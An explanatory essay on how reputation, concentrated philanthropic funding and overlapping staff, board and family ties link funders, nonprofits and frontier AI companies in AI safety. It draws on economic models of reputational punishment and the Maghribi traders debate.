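# How reputation links funders, employers and social circles in AI safety

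## The funders, employers and social circles of AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, for instance by pursuing goals their developers never intended or by helping someone build a weapon. The field is small, and much of its money comes from a few philanthropists. Grantmakers, the people who hire for AI companies and nonprofits, and researchers seeking grants and jobs often know one another, and many of them have held more than one of these roles.

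Reputation here means what people in the field believe about someone's ability, judgement and honesty, whether they have met that person or rely on somebody who has. A reputational economy is a system in which those beliefs work like a currency that people use to get grants, jobs, introductions and invitations. The comparison is loose, because a person who vouches for a colleague risks their own reputation rather than handing it over, and may gain more if the colleague does well.

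The research group Timaeus got its start partly through a mentoring relationship. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland wanted to find out whether "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, could work as a research programme. Evan Hubinger had mentored him in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. Hubinger was also a "regrantor" for Manifund, a funding platform that gives chosen experts budgets to grant at their own discretion. He and three other regrantors gave the project $143,200, its first research funding. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, calls this the "sweet spot" for such a programme, because the mentor knew things about Hoogland's work that an outside donor could not. Manifund publishes its grants, so other funders could see who had backed the project and why. Hoogland says this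 helped win later money, including $500,000 from another funder. Richardson, who works at Manifund, thinks the later money would probably have come anyway, but with less certainty. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation which has a $160 million grant (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026).

A grantmaker's reputation can help a grantee get hired. In 2023, two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, for six months of work on interpretability tools. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Manifund's account doesn't show that the grant led to the job, and the tools may have helped Bloom more than the backers' names did. But Manifund (2025) advertises its public grant write-ups as "social proof" that helps grantees with fundraising and hiring.

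### Four groups

A funder is a person or organisation that gives philanthropic money or guides other people's giving. A grantmaker is the person who decides or recommends who receives the money. At a large funder this is a salaried specialist, while at a small one it may be the founder.

Most of that money goes to nonprofits, organisations without owners to pay. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to keep control of AI models that may not be trustworthy, and METR measures what the most capable models can do. Others train newcomers, write policy proposals or run shared offices. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the reason they lean on philanthropy: US federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors who worry about AI. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and the field's largest funder is also its own main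 funder, which it discloses.)

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and employ many safety researchers. They also decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models, so a nonprofit that tests models needs their goodwill as well as a funder's. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two key outside groups. Redwood got its start, and still gets much of its money, from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving, Redwood and OpenAI therefore all had a stake in how well one small team did its work.

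The remaining group consists of two overlapping social circles. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The rationalist community is made up of people who want to reason more accurately and who gathered around the web forum LessWrong. Neither keeps a membership list, and many people in AI safety belong to neither. But Transformer judges that EA "dominates the AI safety ecosystem", whereas it is a small player in global health. Transformer also doubts that any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area lacks close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier company.

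### How they grew up together

The oldest part of the network is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. His essays on reasoning and the dangers of AI drew readers to LessWrong from 2009. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit those essays, and his long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". This helps explain why the network is so close, since for years the people who took the problem seriously had few colleagues, employers or reviewers except one another.

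GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looked for charities that did the most good per dollar, mainly in global health. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started a foundation called Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that the couple found no infrastructure for donors like themselves, so they worked with GiveWell to build a separate project instead of hiring foundation staff. That project became Open Philanthropy. It has made AI grants since 2015, when few other large donors would have considered them.

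Meanwhile, the companies were hiring from the same group of people. In the early 2010s DeepMind offered people who wanted to work on alignment more resources and research time than a university could, and OpenAI and then Anthropic later did the same. Someone could read LessWrong as a student, train on a philanthropic grant and then join a company, meeting many of the same people at each stage.

The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX planned to give on a similar scale to Open Philanthropy, and their Future Fund made grants to AI safety work through 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. *Longtermist Funders*, an online reference page, describes this as the loss of a significant planned source of funding, which other funders have only partly replaced. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) links the change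 to its "growing multidonor orientation".

### Who gives the money

The most complete public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). This section uses the 1 November 2026 edition. Staff figures are full-time equivalents for AI safety only and include a share of operations staff.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Tuna, Moskovitz and other donors | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
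| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with its own funds | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with British and Swedish arms | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
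| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, a large grantmaker only since 2026 | about $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M | 2 |
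| Manifund | Open funding platform with regrantors | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | | about $566M | about $1,852M | 140 |

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and about 54% of what the funders expect to give in 2026. The same calculation with the bulletin's July figures gives 56%. Coefficient Giving's share is falling even though its own giving is expected to more than double.

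These percentages are approximate. Some rows overlap. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Two funders have no figure for 2025, which slightly raises that year's share. Several of the 2026 numbers are guesses. The least certain is the OpenAI Foundation's, the second largest, because the foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November. Without that row, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

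The figure in Coefficient's row also depends on what is counted. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists to reach $409 million, whereas Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Using the $351 million figure, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 69%. These corrections don't change the broad picture of one very large funder and a dozen much smaller ones.

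Counting donors instead of organisations makes the field look somewhat more concentrated. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient's giving, also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies the rest of the SFF round and pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's influence also extends beyond its own grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone in 2026, and said it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

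AI safety has many small funders. Manifund's grant database tracks more than 800 funders. A researcher who needs $10,000 has several places to ask, but a new organisation that needs $5 million has far fewer. Money from outside the old circle has also been slow to arrive. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

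### How many people work in the field

The best recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. McAleese listed the organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety.

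The method overcounts some people and misses others. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 staff, but a reader from the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. Another reader objected that the total measures employment at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do the same work under a different label, and McAleese agreed. That undercount is probably the larger error. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" when it includes researchers at the big companies and in universities. The field has surely grown since, given the growth in its budgets.

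The narrow count may be more useful for studying reputation. A machine learning professor with a university salary and a government grant can ignore what AI safety funders think. An employee of a nonprofit that those funders support can't do so as easily, and perhaps one or two thousand people are in roughly that position or hoping to be. In a group of that size, it usually takes only a few phone calls to find someone who has worked with a given applicant.

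Far fewer people decide on money. Coefficient has 43 staff on its AI-focused grant teams, which comes to more than $20 million per person in 2026, and Muehlhauser told prospective recruits that they would likely direct over $30 million in their first year. Some funders spread the decisions more widely by involving people from elsewhere in the field. SFF gives about 40 "speculators" budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, and Manifund's regrantors for 2025 included staff of Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research (which was founded as a nonprofit and tests models for deception) and Longview. This brings in more knowledge and more points of view, but it also means that a researcher's colleague or possible future employer may control a grant budget.

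### Formal and informal decisions

A fund's decision to approve a grant and a company's decision to offer a job are formal. Someone has the authority to make them, they leave a record, and unsuccessful applicants know they missed an opportunity. Introductions, references and invitations are informal. Anyone can introduce two people, and those who never get an introduction seldom find out.

In AI safety, informal contact often comes before a formal grant process. Only six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient runs open calls on particular subjects and has invited would-be founders to come forward, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. Muehlhauser says a growing share of the work is spotting a gap, headhunting a founder to fill it and helping the new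 organisation start. Grantmakers can only headhunt people they know about. Manifund encourages its regrantors to ask friends and colleagues for leads, and BlueDot offers the founders it funds introductions to Coefficient and Longview.

The formal step can then be quick. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the grant. Such speed is valuable if the next few years matter as much as Coefficient believes.

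Relying on reputation works less well for people whom nobody has mentioned. One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal for more grantmakers, who claimed expertise in a neighbouring subject, thought applying would be a waste of time without some sign of interest. The commenter had messaged a couple of people, hoping for a quick yes or no, and had heard nothing back.

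## How reputation disciplines people in a small network

People nobody has heard of find it hard to get into AI safety, and people already in the field have a reputation to lose. Suppose a grantee takes money for a year of experiments, does little of the work and sends the funder a misleading report. The funder could sue, but a lawsuit might cost more than the grant, and a judge would struggle to tell laziness from research that failed. It is easier for the funder to stop paying and tell a few people why.

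In a small network, a funder can hurt a grantee more by telling others about a dishonest report than by stopping the money. A hiring manager who hears the story from a former colleague might pick another candidate, and a researcher who was planning a joint project might drop it. Nobody has to organise this, and a grantee who sees it coming may write an honest report in the first place. Economists call it multilateral punishment when a person loses dealings with many parties, and bilateral punishment when only the party they wronged or annoyed withdraws.

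Some evidence suggests that people behave better when others can find out what they did. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes experiments in Kampala in which people divided money with a stranger. They were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving, which suggests that they were thinking about consequences and not just acting on affection for their group. Outside the laboratory, school committees in ethnically mixed parts of western Kenya put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and their schools had less money. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that sanctions work best among people who hear about one another.

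### What a person stands to lose

A short calculation shows why the number of partners matters. Let v be the benefit a person gets from one working relationship each period, say a year. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on a benefit that comes one period later. If δ is 0.9, a benefit worth 1 today counts for 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after.

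Now suppose the person cheats one partner, who ends the relationship from the next period onwards. The person loses δv next period, δ²v in the period after that, and so on. Call the total S. Everything after the first term is just S again, one period later, so S = δv + δS, which gives:

S = (δ/(1−δ))·v

The person has n partners altogether. The cheated one certainly withdraws, and each of the other n−1 learns of the cheating and withdraws with probability q. On average the person therefore loses 1 + q(n−1) relationships, and the expected loss is:

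L = (δ/(1−δ))·v·[1 + q(n−1)]

With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, each lost relationship is a loss of 9, which is the most a person with one partner can lose by cheating. With five partners and q = 0.8, a person who cheats can expect to lose 4.2 relationships, so L is 37.8. A gain of 20 would therefore make cheating worthwhile for the person with one partner but not for the person with five.

The result is sensitive to δ. If δ is 0.5, the same five partners produce an expected loss of only 4.2. People who expect to leave the field soon have less reason to protect their reputation in it, and the same may be true of people who think AI will upend everything within a few years.

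The formula assumes that everyone who hears the news hears it at once. Wolitzky gives a more general version in which partners have different values and may hear the news at different times. If the other four partners react five periods later than the cheated one, L falls from 37.8 to about 26. Fast gossip therefore deters cheating more than slow gossip, even if the same people eventually hear it.

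Having more partners doesn't always deter a person from cheating. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied companies that collude in several markets, and found that under some conditions the number of markets made no difference to whether they could keep colluding. Similarly, a person who can cheat five partners at once risks five relationships but also gains five times as much, so the temptation grows as fast as the punishment. Extra partners do help deter cheating when dealings with them happen at different times, since the person can then cheat only one before the others hear about it.

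Overlapping relationships also help keep people honest when some relationships are more tempting to abuse than others. Suppose a researcher could gain 12 by cheating an employer and 5 by cheating a friend, and each relationship is worth 9 in future benefits. If the relationships are separate, the researcher cheats the employer, because 12 is more than 9. If the employer and the friend would both withdraw after either betrayal, the researcher would gain at most 17 by cheating and lose 18, so the researcher stays honest with both. In AI safety, where colleagues are often friends or housemates, people can probably rely on promises that a purely professional relationship wouldn't support. But someone who quarrels with a colleague can also lose friends.

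### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers. A merchant in Egypt who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent to sell it there. The merchant couldn't see what price the agent got, so the agent could report a lower one and keep the difference.

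Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders dealt with this problem through a "coalition" whose members shared news about agents. An agent who cheated one trader could expect to lose work from the rest.

In Greif's model, a merchant who has lost nothing can have reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated someone else, even without loyalty or anger. All agents are equally inclined to cheat, and the fear of losing business keeps them honest. An agent whom everyone avoids has little business left to lose, so he is more likely to cheat the next merchant who hires him. Each merchant therefore does better to hire somebody else, provided he expects the others to do so too. If merchants expect only the victim and the victim's close associates to react, they have no reason to join in, and either expectation can sustain itself.

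One of the main cases is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained in a letter that his correspondent was ashamed to receive mail from him. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abūn.

Both the case and the theory are disputed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They read Abūn's letter as evidence of an accusation in a court of law, and place the merchant who shunned Abūn 315 miles away, not in Sicily. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that *majlis*, the word they take to mean a law court, meant any place where people gathered. He also finds it hard to believe that the merchant didn't write to his relatives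 in Sicily.

In another case, Khallūf ben Mūsā sold a partner's pepper cheaply and later sold his own for more. He shared the extra profit, though no law required it and he planned to do less business with that partner. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end an awkward partnership smoothly. The letter seems compatible with both explanations.

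The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his own timeline of the argument, Greif says his critics began in 2008 by calling the legal system the main mechanism, and by 2012 held that the evidence was too thin to rank it against reputation. Goldberg (2011) takes a middle position in *Making Reputation Work*, arguing that the business community did act as a group to enforce good conduct, but in a rather different way from the one Greif described.

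Judging by the letters, a trader with a bad name probably lost business even with people he hadn't harmed. The letters don't establish that this would have kept trade honest without courts. The first, weaker claim is the relevant one for AI safety. People there also have contracts and employment law, but much of what a funder wants, such as real effort and candour about failed experiments, is hard to check, as the price of pepper in Sicily was for the traders.

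### How news travels

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) describes a community that can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Everyone behaves well until somebody cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet, as do their victims. Cheating spreads through the group until it comes back to the person who started it, so someone patient enough will prefer not to start.

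This result is remarkable, but it describes real communities poorly. The mechanism punishes everybody for one person's offence, and it is fragile. Wolitzky, drawing on work with Takuo Sugaya, shows that cooperation collapses in a large anonymous group if each member has even a small chance of being someone who always cheats. When several such people are already present, one more person cheating hardly changes what anyone experiences, so an ordinary member has little reason not to cheat.

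Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that the community updates systematically. This setting is much closer to AI safety, where people know one another's names and ask around before they hire. Gossip is one way to update these labels. If everyone who knows a story tells one new person each week, 1,100 people, roughly the narrow count of the field in 2025, could all hear it within 11 weeks. Someone who relied only on their own experience and met one person a week would need about 21 years to meet them all.

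How fast news spreads depends on who knows whom. The sociologist James Coleman's *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) uses the term "closure" for a network in which a person's contacts also know each other. If Ann deals with Bob and Carla, who have never met, each of them has to respond to her behaviour alone. If Bob and Carla are friends, they can share what they know and act together. Coleman's example was New York's wholesale diamond trade, in which merchants let each other inspect bags of valuable stones in private, without insurance. The merchants belonged to a close Jewish community, and one who stole stones would have lost family, religious and neighbourhood ties along with the business.

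In the formula, closure raises q. *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), by the sociologist Ronald Burt, explains that members of a closed network are more likely to detect bad behaviour because they have more channels of communication. In later theoretical work that supports this point, Wolitzky reports that when each person can have only a limited number of contacts, cooperation is strongest in groups where everyone is connected to everyone else.

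Mark Granovetter, another sociologist, put more weight on the relationships themselves. His *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985) argued that economic life is "embedded" in personal relationships, which create trust and discourage cheating. He observed that people prefer to deal with someone of known reputation, but would rather rely on a trusted informant who has dealt with that person, and most of all on their own past experience with them. He also warned that a person whom others trust completely can cheat them more badly than a stranger could, as when someone trusted with the accounts embezzles from them.

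Wolitzky also discusses a study of how trust passes through intermediaries in two shantytowns in Lima. The researchers asked several hundred residents whom they spent time with and which friends they borrowed from. Indirect connections mattered about as much as direct ones, but the weakest relationship in a chain largely determined how useful the chain was. The same probably holds for job references, so a warm recommendation from a famous researcher doesn't help much if the researcher barely knows the applicant.

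### When gossip makes people too certain

Burt has also questioned whether closed networks make people better informed. His *Bandwidth and Echo* compares two hypotheses. According to the bandwidth hypothesis, more connections carry more information, so people form a more accurate picture of each other. According to the echo hypothesis, people tend to share stories that fit the prevailing opinion in a conversation, so everyone becomes more confident without learning much, which Burt calls "ignorant certainty".

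Ordinary politeness is enough to make a group's opinion of someone more extreme. If a colleague complains that someone is difficult to work with, it is easier to offer a similar story than to defend the absent person. The colleague takes this as confirmation and repeats the complaint elsewhere with more conviction. *Ron Burt Says to Beware of Mobs* describes how colleagues bond over a joke about someone at the edge of their group, and how sympathetic gossip ends up "amplifying opinions to extremes". The same happens with praise, so a closed network may overrate its favourites as well as underrate its outcasts.

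The two hypotheses could both be right, about different kinds of news. More channels should help facts spread accurately, such as whether someone returned a grant. The echo is likely to be stronger for opinions, such as whether someone has good judgement. A grantmaker who hears the same opinion from five people may be hearing five independent observations, or one observation that the other four have repeated.

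A closed circle may be slow to hear of new ideas, even if its gossip is accurate and keeps members in line. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt reviewed research on how people benefit from their connections and found that linking otherwise separate groups generally mattered more than belonging to a tightly connected one.

### The conditions it needs

Inaccurate news is unfair to innocent people and weakens the deterrent against cheating. Suppose that the other four partners withdraw from a cheat with probability 0.8, as before, but that false rumours lead them to withdraw from an honest person with probability 0.3. An honest person then expects to lose 10.8 and a cheat 37.8, so cheating adds only 27 to the expected loss. If rumours made the other partners withdraw from honest people as often as from cheats, only the cheated partner's own reaction would deter cheating.

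Accurate news also requires people to report what they know. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and researchers who studied transactions from 2006 and 2007 found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. eBay stopped sellers from doing this in 2008. A grantee who had a bad experience with a funder faces a similar risk and may say nothing.

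Harsh punishment can make the silence worse. Wolitzky describes models in which people report honestly on one another if exclusion is temporary but not if it is permanent. Temporary exclusion deters less, though. In the example with five partners, the loss from a five-period exclusion is 15.5, compared with 37.8 for permanent exclusion. A community that wants honest reports may therefore have to accept a weaker penalty, at least in these models.

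Members must also roughly agree on what counts as wrongdoing. Most people in AI safety would condemn faked results, but they disagree about whether it is wrong to work on more capable models at a frontier AI company. If half of those who would otherwise withdraw see nothing wrong with an action, q drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the expected loss drops to 23.4. Disagreement also makes the penalty hard to predict, since it depends on which partners a person has.

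Finally, exclusion hurts only if people can't easily replace what they lose. If someone can get half the value of each lost relationship elsewhere, the loss falls by half, to 18.9. An AI safety researcher can't come back under a new name, as a cheat online sometimes can, but one who is a good machine learning engineer can take an ordinary technology job. Someone whose skills and friendships are all tied to AI safety has fewer alternatives, so the same rumour can do them much more harm.

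### Misconduct and unwelcome honesty

The formula has three inputs: the value of a person's relationships, the weight they put on the future and the probability that others will withdraw. It doesn't include whether the person did anything wrong. Suppose a researcher publishes a finding that a respected organisation's safety tests don't work. If the researcher's partners are as likely to withdraw as they would be from a cheat, the researcher's expected loss is also 37.8. The real loss could be smaller, because some people may admire the honesty and offer new work. We would need evidence about AI safety to know whether critics in the field do suffer such losses.

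The theory doesn't guarantee that a group will punish the right things. Kandori's result about labels covers any outcome that benefits the members, and a group can benefit from keeping quiet about its failures. Bernheim and Whinston's companies, for example, used the threat of punishment to enforce a price-fixing agreement among themselves, even though a company that broke it by lowering its prices would have helped its customers.

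People also don't have to believe that someone is bad to avoid them. In Greif's model, a merchant turns away a cheat because other merchants will, and the same logic would work against someone with an undeserved bad name. Each merchant might privately think the accusation false and still find it safer to hire another agent. This may be what happened to Abūn. According to Goldberg's earlier research, which Greif quotes, Abūn cleared himself of the embezzlement charge but then had little success keeping or extending his circle of business associates.

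To tell the two kinds of case apart, a group needs a way to examine the facts that doesn't depend on what everyone already thinks. The Maghribis had judges and communal leaders, and Greif himself says that courts helped define what counted as cheating and made it public. When a trader in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money stopped paying him. Edwards and Ogilvie see a working legal system in this case, while Greif sees the power of reputation. Yaḥyā wrote that he would accept the court's decision and only wanted it to clear his name.

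## Shared staff, boards and family ties between funders, nonprofits and AI companies

Someone who works for a funder and also sits on an AI company's board hears what people in both places think of a researcher. Sociologists call this double role an interlock. They mostly study directors who sit on two companies' boards, but advisers, former employees and married couples also connect organisations in AI safety. Here, an interlock is a link between two organisations through a person who serves, advises or recently worked at both, or through close family.

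### Counting the links

To measure interlocks, list people down the side of a table and organisations across the top, and enter 1 wherever a person belongs to an organisation. Here is an imaginary example:

| | Funder | AI company | Testing group | Research group | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
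| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two organisations have a link if at least one person has a 1 in both columns. Priya links the funder to the AI company. Tom and Omar both link the funder to the testing group, which still counts as one link. Lena belongs to three organisations and so makes three links. That gives five links altogether.

A group of n organisations has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so five organisations have 10. Five of those pairs are linked, so the density, which is the share of possible links that are present, is 0.5.

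If Tom resigned, the density would stay at 0.5, because Omar would still link the funder to the testing group. If Lena resigned, it would fall to 0.2. A network can look close-knit because of one or two people. The density also depends on which organisations are included. Adding a sixth that shared nobody with the others would lower it to 5/15, or 0.33.

### Documented ties

Karnofsky (2024) wrote about leaving Open Philanthropy in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, and Carlsmith did the same in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Karnofsky's next job was at Anthropic, where his wife is president. Anthropic named the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term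 Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the dates of two early resignations.

| Who | Organisations | Tie | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | Co-founder of one, director of the other | 2017–2021 | Mathews and Goldman |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | OpenAI, Anthropic | Early employees of one, co-founders of the other | Left OpenAI in late 2020 | Mathews and Goldman |
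| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic | Married to Anthropic's president | On Open Philanthropy's staff until 2024 | Karnofsky |
| Holden Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic | Moved from one to the other | January 2025 | Mathews and Goldman |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic | Moved from one to the other | November 2025 | Carlsmith |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center (ARC), Anthropic | Founder of one, trustee of the other | 2023 to April 2024 | *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* |
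| Paul Christiano | ARC, Coefficient Giving | Married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient | Reported in late 2025 | Transformer |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI, ARC | Worked at one, now runs the other | At OpenAI 2018–2023 | Transformer |
| METR's staff | ARC, METR | METR began as an ARC project | No date given | Transformer |
| METR's staff | Coefficient Giving, METR | METR hired former Coefficient employees | No date given | Transformer |

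Counting any past tie, eight of the ten pairs among Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and METR have a link. The two pairs without one are METR and OpenAI, and METR and Anthropic. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, so the real number may well be higher.

Counting only ties known to date from the past two years leaves one pair, Coefficient and Anthropic, and a density of 0.1. The density therefore depends heavily on how "recently" is defined. Neither number describes AI safety as a whole, because these five organisations are among those best known for sharing people.

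### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed there that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

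The disclosure was unusually frank, but it didn't show whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant to strangers. Its ties to OpenAI staff made it better informed but less impartial. Amodei and Christiano probably understood OpenAI's research better than almost anyone else a funder could have consulted, but because they worked there, their good opinion of it was weak evidence that the grant was wise.

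Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The Amodeis had left the company in late 2020 to found Anthropic with other early OpenAI employees. According to Mathews and Goldman, the Amodeis left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. Karnofsky's marriage now linked the field's largest funder to a new frontier AI company.

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He said he no longer did much grantmaking, and that it was a serious problem if people were confused about this. He wanted to get away from the "power dynamics" of philanthropy, and thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding was clearer, especially given his marriage. He kept his seat on its board "at least for the time being".

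A reader suggested that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked if he would do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no". He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of the shares.

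He was right that selling wouldn't have made him neutral, but it would have left him with one reason to favour Anthropic instead of two. The second part of his answer is harder to assess, because a person can sincerely support policies that would hurt a company and still judge that company more kindly than its rivals.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He had promoted responsible scaling before he took the job. He reports to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, rather than to his wife, Daniela Amodei. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, although Kaplan and Amodei are both co-founders of the company.

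### Carlsmith's move

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI, such as how soon transformative systems might arrive and how dangerous they might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He therefore brought the company a good understanding of Open Philanthropy's thinking, more than any control over its grants.

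Carlsmith discusses at length the objections to his decision to join Anthropic. One is that the company already employs too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise it. He accepts this as a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on making it worse. He thought this particular work suited him notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

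Carlsmith also negotiated terms with Anthropic for his public writing. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to keep its communications staff informally updated about his plans for AI-related writing. He still expects some friction, because social pressure can restrict what people say even when the rules allow it. He said he would treat serious interference with his writing as a strong reason to leave.

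### Christiano, ARC and METR

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding ARC, a nonprofit that does alignment research. METR started inside ARC and later became a separate organisation. ARC's current head, Jacob Hilton, is another former OpenAI researcher.

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Transformer, he still led its safety work in late 2025 and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety work. Either may have changed jobs since.

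METR has also hired people from Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. These connections could make METR gentler with the companies and funders its staff know. They could also make it more effective, since people who have worked inside an AI company know which questions to ask about its tests. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these tensions in good faith. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sources are part of the network themselves, and people acting in good faith can still share their friends' blind spots.

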